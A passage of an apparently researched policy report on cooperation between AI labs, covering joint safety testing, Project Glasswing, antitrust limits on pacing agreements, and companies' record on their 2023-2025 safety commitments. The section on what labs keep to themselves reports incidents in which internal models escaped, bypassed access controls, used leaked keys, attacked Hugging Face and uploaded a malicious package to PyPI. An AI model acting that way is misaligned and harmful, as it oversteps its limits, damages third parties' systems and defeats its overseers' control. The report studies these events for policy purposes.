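Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, which could have biased the results, and most of its tests used a format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Even so, neither company seems to have used the exercise mainly as advertising. Anthropic reported that a rival's model behaved better than its own Opus 4, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better than o3 at sticking to its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

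The exercise had a limited effect, since OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had launched that model before the two companies published their results. It seems to have most valued seeing its models in situations it had not thought to test, such as whistleblowing. It also found the tests fairly easy to run, which suggests that rivals could do this often if they wanted to.

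Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview that collaboration between labs on safety testing was increasingly important (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). He and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, hoped to run more joint tests, covering more subjects and future models (TechBriefly, 2025). But Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which lists the company's alignment research, shows no second joint exercise up to July 2026.

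Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models by itself. In the summer of 2026 it ran simulations on its own models and on those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026). A company can test the models its rivals already sell with little help from them, but it needs their consent to test a model before release, when the results could still delay the launch. The 2025 exercise did not include unreleased models. Musk's proposal would give rivals a week or two with each new model before its release.

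### Finding flaws in other people's software

Project Glasswing passes information in a different direction. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Meserole mentions the project along with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which also gives advanced tools to trusted defenders. He also cites an earlier case in which Mozilla worked with a team from Anthropic to make its Firefox browser more secure.

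When a software maker fixes a flaw that Mythos has found, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic did not need a promise from any of them to start Glasswing, and it gave up no advantage by revealing flaws in other companies' software. It did give up sales by holding Mythos back, which makes Glasswing better evidence of restraint than sharing jailbreaks, though Anthropic also had its reputation to protect.

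The arrangement's weakness is that one company decides who gets help first. Meserole expects small water, energy and healthcare operators and local governments to be especially exposed to AI-assisted attacks, because automation makes poorly defended targets worth an attacker's time. Repairs to widely used software will help them if they install the updates. A programme for selected organisations will help them less if they aren't selected, or if their weaknesses lie in old equipment its maker no longer supports.

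### The talks of September 2026

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so the talks began before Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, adds that Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

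Lehane saw no need for an antitrust exemption. Within a week, however, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow AI development.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had been discussing a common standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. Its later article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, Hassabis's model for such a body, does have government oversight.

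Lehane's disclosure left out important details. *AI三巨頭密談數週，它們擔心的是什麼？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article about the talks, notes that Bloomberg did not mention any common standards, means of enforcing them or starting date. Lehane also did not say whether the companies had discussed how fast to develop their models. An agreement on speed would require checks on unreleased models, and nobody has reported that the three companies agreed to any. The Accord, which all three signed two weeks later, promises regular meetings, but these would not by themselves give any company access to a rival's models.

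### What the labs keep to themselves

There is fairly good evidence that companies most readily share information about outside attackers and test methods. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, two companies ran their tests on each other's models in the 2025 exercise, and founders and philanthropists both paid for a virology test that anyone in the field can request. It is harder to establish what companies hold back, because a well-kept secret leaves no evidence, but several episodes give some indication.

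A company's failures tend to become public once they have affected somebody else. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI did not reveal that its own models were responsible until days later, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The public first heard about the attack from the victim, though OpenAI may have been investigating before it disclosed its role.

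Both labs were more forthcoming afterwards. 林 writes that OpenAI widened its investigation and reported that models had also bypassed access controls and used leaked passwords or keys. On 9 September Anthropic published an analysis of its own incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned of problems this serious, and hired METR to investigate, with access to records and staff. Labs do disclose some failures, then, but these had reached other people's computers, where the owners might have noticed them. Outsiders can't know how many similar incidents never left a company's own network.

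The Forum's agreement does little to fill this gap, since none of its three categories covers a company's own accidents. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections to encourage companies to share information. An episode that became public shortly afterwards shows why companies might want such protections. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon flagged a jailbreak-type vulnerability that eventually led to US export controls on Anthropic. Government and industry had no agreed scale for rating the severity of such flaws, and one of Axios' sources thought a scale might have prevented the controls.

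Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, and jailbreaks are the kind of information its members exchange most easily. The episode suggests that a company's willingness to share a warning depends less on its subject than on who would be harmed by sharing it. A lab loses little by passing on a jailbreak that works against every company's models. If the same jailbreak could lead the government to restrict one company, that company has a reason to keep quiet, and its rivals have a reason to report the problem and perhaps exaggerate it. An agreed severity scale would reduce both temptations.

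It is less clear whether companies tell each other about unreleased capabilities. The Forum's agreement covers them, and the Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared information under the agreement. But its examples were vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols, and it did not mention any company telling its rivals what a new model could do. Published policies also give companies wide discretion over what they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks for sharing with governments and other companies because of phrases like "may" and "aim to". Under that framework, the company commits only to "aim to" tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, and to consider telling anyone else.

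Governments have had trouble keeping up as well. Meserole argued that Mythos should not have surprised anyone, because researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best models would score about 87 per cent on a well-known programming test a year later, and Mythos scored 93. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored only about 80, though, so Mythos was still a sizeable improvement. Meserole also conceded that policymakers knew little about where the trend was heading. The Forum had existed for almost three years by then, and he had joined it to help get such information out of the industry.

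As far as outsiders can tell, companies guard their schedules most closely. None of the channels described here is known to carry a company's plans for training or releasing its next model, which a pacing agreement would depend on. Executives may discuss these plans in private, but they have strong commercial reasons not to, and antitrust lawyers would advise against it.

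## Does competition law allow rival companies to agree on safety?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, probably allows most of what AI companies do together today. They can very likely warn one another about attackers and agree on how to test a model. An agreement on pacing, meaning to release models later or improve them more slowly, is much riskier, and an American court could find it illegal without considering why the companies made it. The law is therefore most likely to prohibit the form of restraint that rivals already find hardest to keep up.

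### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two ways courts decide what is unreasonable. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts need only proof of the agreement and accept no justification for it. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

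Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab may slow down on its own. But Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties needed to sustain a joint slowdown would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases even if the federal government approves of the pact.

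Article 101 of the EU treaty similarly bans agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves much of it in place. Labs could use this exemption to defend a safety agreement, although they would have to explain how slower development promotes progress. They would also have to decide for themselves whether they qualify. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards since then covers sustainability.

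A case about diesel cars suggests which agreements between rivals European competition law allows. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, paid no fine. The Commission did not object to the companies' common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

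### From threat data to speed limits

The possible agreements between AI labs run from fairly safe to very risky:

| Agreement | What each lab gives up | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Little, if prices and product plans stay out of it | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Common test standards | Some freedom in how it tests; it still decides when to release | Rule of reason, fairly low risk unless the tests shut out smaller firms |
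| Common release threshold | The freedom to sell a model that fails the shared test | Uncertain; a court could see a quality standard or a limit on output |
| Joint limit on speed | The freedom to improve its products as fast as it can | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

The legal risk of a release threshold depends a good deal on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, and much higher if the labs sign a pact. In an intermediate version, each lab has its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend,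 but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

Even the safer kinds of agreement make company lawyers nervous. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The caution makes some sense, because telling a rival that a network address belongs to a copier is information sharing, but agreeing with the rival to cut that customer off could look like a boycott.

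It is hard to know how much of the silence is due to the law, because a company that doesn't want to share something can use antitrust as an excuse. The evidence that the law is responsible comes mainly from the labs, their employees and people who want the law changed, including those who wrote the Just Security article and helped to shape a bill on the subject. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart.

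### The car makers and the engineers

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced pollution from cars. The companies had shared their patents on pollution controls and presented the arrangement as cooperative research. According to the government, they had also agreed that none of them would install the equipment before the others did. They settled that autumn without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the accusations.

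A pacing agreement would be nearly the reverse of this, because the AI labs would delay a dangerous product until its safeguards were ready, whereas the car makers allegedly delayed the safety equipment itself. The case is more worrying for common safety standards, which otherwise look harmless. The public gains if labs agree on minimum safeguards and compete to exceed them. But if they agree not to exceed that minimum, or not to add a safeguard before a set date, they are doing what the government accused the car makers of. The two kinds of agreement can look alike from outside, and the car makers' programme had run for more than fifteen years before the government sued.

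The other precedent is an actual court ruling and is more awkward for the labs. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public. Labs defending a pacing agreement could therefore avoid the per se rule and still lose the case.

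The usual case for pacing is that competition makes labs careless, so they should agree to compete less. This is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more generous to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. That may be so, but the second reason also applies to engineers, since a badly built bridge endangers drivers who didn't hire them.

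But the engineers lost a case about prices, and the ruling did not stop them from agreeing on how to calculate whether a bridge will stand up. AI labs could defend a common safety test in terms the Court accepts. They could argue that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, and that a shared test lets customers compare products, so the labs compete on safety too. That argument would be much harder to make for an agreement to limit how fast the labs develop AI.

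### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted might be illegal. He thought it would help if the US government mediated talks between labs "or at least" enabled them by granting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", in which case officials would not have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or a new law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports both statements.

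Altman and Amodei disagreed less than it seems, because they had different measures in mind. Altman had just promised to match Anthropic's offer to let in embedded evaluators, which a company can do without its rivals' agreement. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, and competitors can't agree on those without legal risk. The antitrust lawyer Miller partly supports Altman in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Miller thinks existing routes leave the labs more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests.

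On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They also allege that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

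The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that it includes both Amodei's line about a waiver and Altman's reply. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Executives don't agree on a speed or a date by praising an essay, and if Amodei says he needs a waiver before coordinating, he arguably hasn't coordinated yet. But the suit does expose a weakness in his request, because subscribers could still sue even if a federal agency promised not to.

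### Ways round the problem

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, both often take months, and neither protects companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. A letter would be much more useful for a lasting arrangement, such as a standards body, than for an urgent warning.

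General guidance would be quicker to use, but in late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. Two free-market think tanks responded. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center said they should ask whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes competitors or suppresses innovation. Sharing jailbreaks would easily pass that test, but an agreement to pace AI development may well fail it.

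The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture are guaranteed a rule-of-reason analysis, and if they lose, they pay actual rather than triple damages. But this requires a formal arrangement, so it does little for a researcher who has found a flaw and wants to call a colleague at another lab that afternoon. The law also covers standards bodies if their procedures are open and balanced, so a body run by three labs for themselves might not qualify. It doesn't protect agreements about when members may sell their own products.

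Government can lead the coordination, but an official's involvement does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. He also considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

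Congress could instead permit such agreements without requiring them, as it did with sharing information about cyber threats. The Justice Department and the FTC announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing this information, but companies remained unsure, and in December 2015 Congress wrote an antitrust exemption into law.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced on 23 July 2026, follows that model. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with making weapons, theft of models by hostile countries, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Companies could share information about these risks, help one another address them, and coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and, if sued, prove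 they had acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

The bill would probably protect labs that jointly held back a model they couldn't reliably control. It is less suited to a general limit on the pace of AI progress, because the labs would have to tie the limit to one of the listed risks. A leading company might also lose its protection under the word "only" if it wanted safety but was glad to keep its lead or save money on computing. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

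### What the authorities have said since

American officials have mostly been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His reason, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), was that the regulations would already protect existing companies from new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

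Another senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October the administration had become more critical. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This request went much further than the "narrow waiver" for conversations in Amodei's essay, which makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand.

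Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, defended regulation of AI and warned about the concentration of economic power (laSexta, *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*, 2026). She also argued that competition between AI companies reduces the risk, a view that leaves little room for a pact between them.

Critics outside government have been blunter. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust specialists quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though in calmer terms. The most common view was that existing law is adequate if the agencies add guidance or answer requests for review letters promptly. One specialist said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned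 that if regulators accept safety as an excuse for less competition, they will soon have to consider other social goals. A third opposed an exemption because American antitrust law has long disfavoured exemptions. This specialist wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the big developers had already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public.

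## Did companies keep the safety promises they made from 2023 to 2025?

Companies kept many of these promises in part. They did best at publishing documents, and most of the large developers released reports on their models and policies for handling dangerous ones. They did worse at letting outsiders see how they worked, and by July 2026 four leading labs had weakened or withdrawn their pledges to stop if their safeguards fell behind. Hardly any of the promises came with a way to check them, so much of the record is what companies chose to disclose.

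### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress hasn't passed such a law, so the promises presumably still stand. The text leaves open whether a state transparency law would end any of them.

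The promises covered fewer models than the announcement suggested. In July they applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so they did not cover a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The promises then covered new top models from companies behind the frontier, but still left out smaller, cheaper models, which may reach far more people.

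Some promises were fairly exact. Companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its safety tests, main limitations and the results of attacks by testers. Other promises were so loose that they would be hard to break. For instance, companies would "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy.

### How 16 companies scored

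Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored companies on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

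| Promise | How exact it was | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | Named the dangers, but not how much testing was enough | 35% |
| Share information on risks | Companies would "work toward" it | 53% |
| Protect model weights | Named access limits and a programme against insider threats | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Named bounties and prizes, but not every kind of flaw they must cover | 34% |
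| Mark AI-made audio and images | Required a watermark or record of origin, and a tool to check it | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | Listed what each report should contain | 64% |
| Research risks to society | Companies would "commit generally" to several broad aims | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Gave examples, such as climate change and cancer | 35% |

Companies scored an average of 52 per cent in the version published in October 2025 and 53 per cent in the newest version. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it signed a year after the first group and so had less time to produce anything.

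The scores don't show that companies keep exact promises better than vague ones. The most exact promises include both the one with the highest average score and the one with the lowest. The highest average, for watermarking, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any promise.

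Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The newest version of the study gives two conflicting averages for companies' scores on protecting them. The abstract gives 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies, including Palantir, at zero. The tables give Palantir full marks, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 23 per cent. Either average is the worst result of the eight.

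The seven July signers averaged 69 per cent, and the eight September signers averaged 44.6. Giving Palantir zero for weight security would lower the second figure to about 43, so the discrepancy doesn't explain the gap. The gap probably has little to do with signing early. Six of the July signers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below several companies that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better.

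### What a high score leaves out

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero for a promise if they found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept it. Except for public reporting, companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and with weight security they have a decent reason not to, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. A company that scored zero for weight security may therefore have good or terrible security. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points for it, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

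A company can earn points for disclosure without being safe. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Rushed tests can still earn full marks because the indicators record whether a company tested for the right dangers, not whether it allowed enough time to find them.

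Bounties for reporting flaws show a similar gap. The White House had named "unsafe behaviors" as an example of what bounties should uncover. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks. A programme limited to ordinary software bugs seems a poor way to keep the promise. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly.

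Companies' own accounts do little to show whether they kept their promises. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for progress reports in December 2024. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, described extensive testing of its Nova models and work with outside specialists on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but gave no results. Google's reply, in the same collection, went through the commitments one by one. As part of its evidence that it had shared information on risks, Google cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, which were a later set of promises.

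The scores also do not measure what the promises changed. Google told the Brennan Center that its work on responsible AI went back to 2014, so some of what earned it points might have happened anyway. To measure the effect of the 2023 promises, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and no company published that information.

### Seoul and the February deadline

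In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it considered intolerable, with the details due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit.

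This part of the promise was easy for some companies. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with similar ones within months. Several others published theirs in the week of the deadline.

About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed finished frameworks from nine of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a policy for severe risks. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

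The companies promised to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

The missing companies seem to have faced few consequences for being late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered the same twelve companies in its December 2025 update as in March, though xAI had since finished its framework. Even these twelve companies' frameworks often fell short of the promise not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous. According to METR's comparison, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had neither. xAI's described thresholds and procedures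 that the company "may utilize", which doesn't commit it to using them.

### What the graders think

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They judged the frameworks on how well each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and decides who is responsible.

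| Company | Safety framework, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

Zhipu and Mistral, which both signed in Seoul, still had no full framework in mid-2026. xAI had one, but the reviewers graded it only slightly above Zhipu and Alibaba, which had none. The reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. They objected that OpenAI's executives could overrule its internal safety advisory group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

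The Institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the Institute's own survey. But neither counts towards the framework grade, and the ranking is broadly consistent with other evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the White House scores.

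Companies have made some progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps towards structured frameworks, but found the frameworks limited in scope and independent oversight. The 2026 edition describes fuller frameworks from five American companies, which published or updated them as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Legal requirements may therefore partly explain these documents, which began as voluntary promises.

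The reviewers were harshest about pledges to pause. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own as their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases because of what competitors might do. One complaint was that this "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Google's late report and OpenAI's exception

In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. The card appeared about three weeks later, and critics said it lacked detail. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google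 of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

The White House text required a report for significant "model public releases" and made no exception for experimental ones, but it set no deadline. Google can therefore argue that its late report met the commitment. But the critics have the better argument, because the public was already using the model, whatever Google called the release. A safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and three weeks is a long time when companies release new models every few months.

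OpenAI rewrote its framework a month after the Gemini release. The new version kept a firm rule that OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. But OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could help.

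OpenAI set conditions on this exception. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than nothing, and a public announcement would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and it would be deciding while losing customers to a rival.

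The reasoning is also stronger for some dangers than for others. OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding an explanation of how to make a particular weapon if a rival's model already gives the same explanation. But a second model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from the first, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify OpenAI taking the same risk.

### Anthropic's disappearing pause

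Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more openly than most companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every version since 2023, which makes it possible to follow what happened to the promises:

| Version | Notable change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
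| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next danger level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring its "ASL-3" security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause alone with promises that depend on competitors | A careful lab that paused alone could leave careless ones to set the pace |
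| 3.4, July 2026 | Limited the fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely |

Not every change loosened the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in April 2026 version 3.2 let the trust that helps oversee Anthropic demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Some of the looser rules may also be improvements, since a test written in 2023 could easily miss a danger that appeared in 2025. The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards that Anthropic requires for models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. Whatever the merits of its reasoning about insiders, Anthropic made that standard easier to meet just before putting it into effect for the first time that same month.

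Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made the largest change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's statement that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old policy as defining the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep risk acceptable. The new policy still describes such safeguards, but as recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

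Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but a longer laboratory study was inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

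The first and third reasons are candid and fairly convincing. A company shouldn't promise what it can't do. But a lab that can't build the safeguards it once considered necessary could also conclude that it shouldn't build the model, which is what the old promise to pause was for. Anthropic rejects that conclusion because it expects its rivals to continue anyway. It also acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

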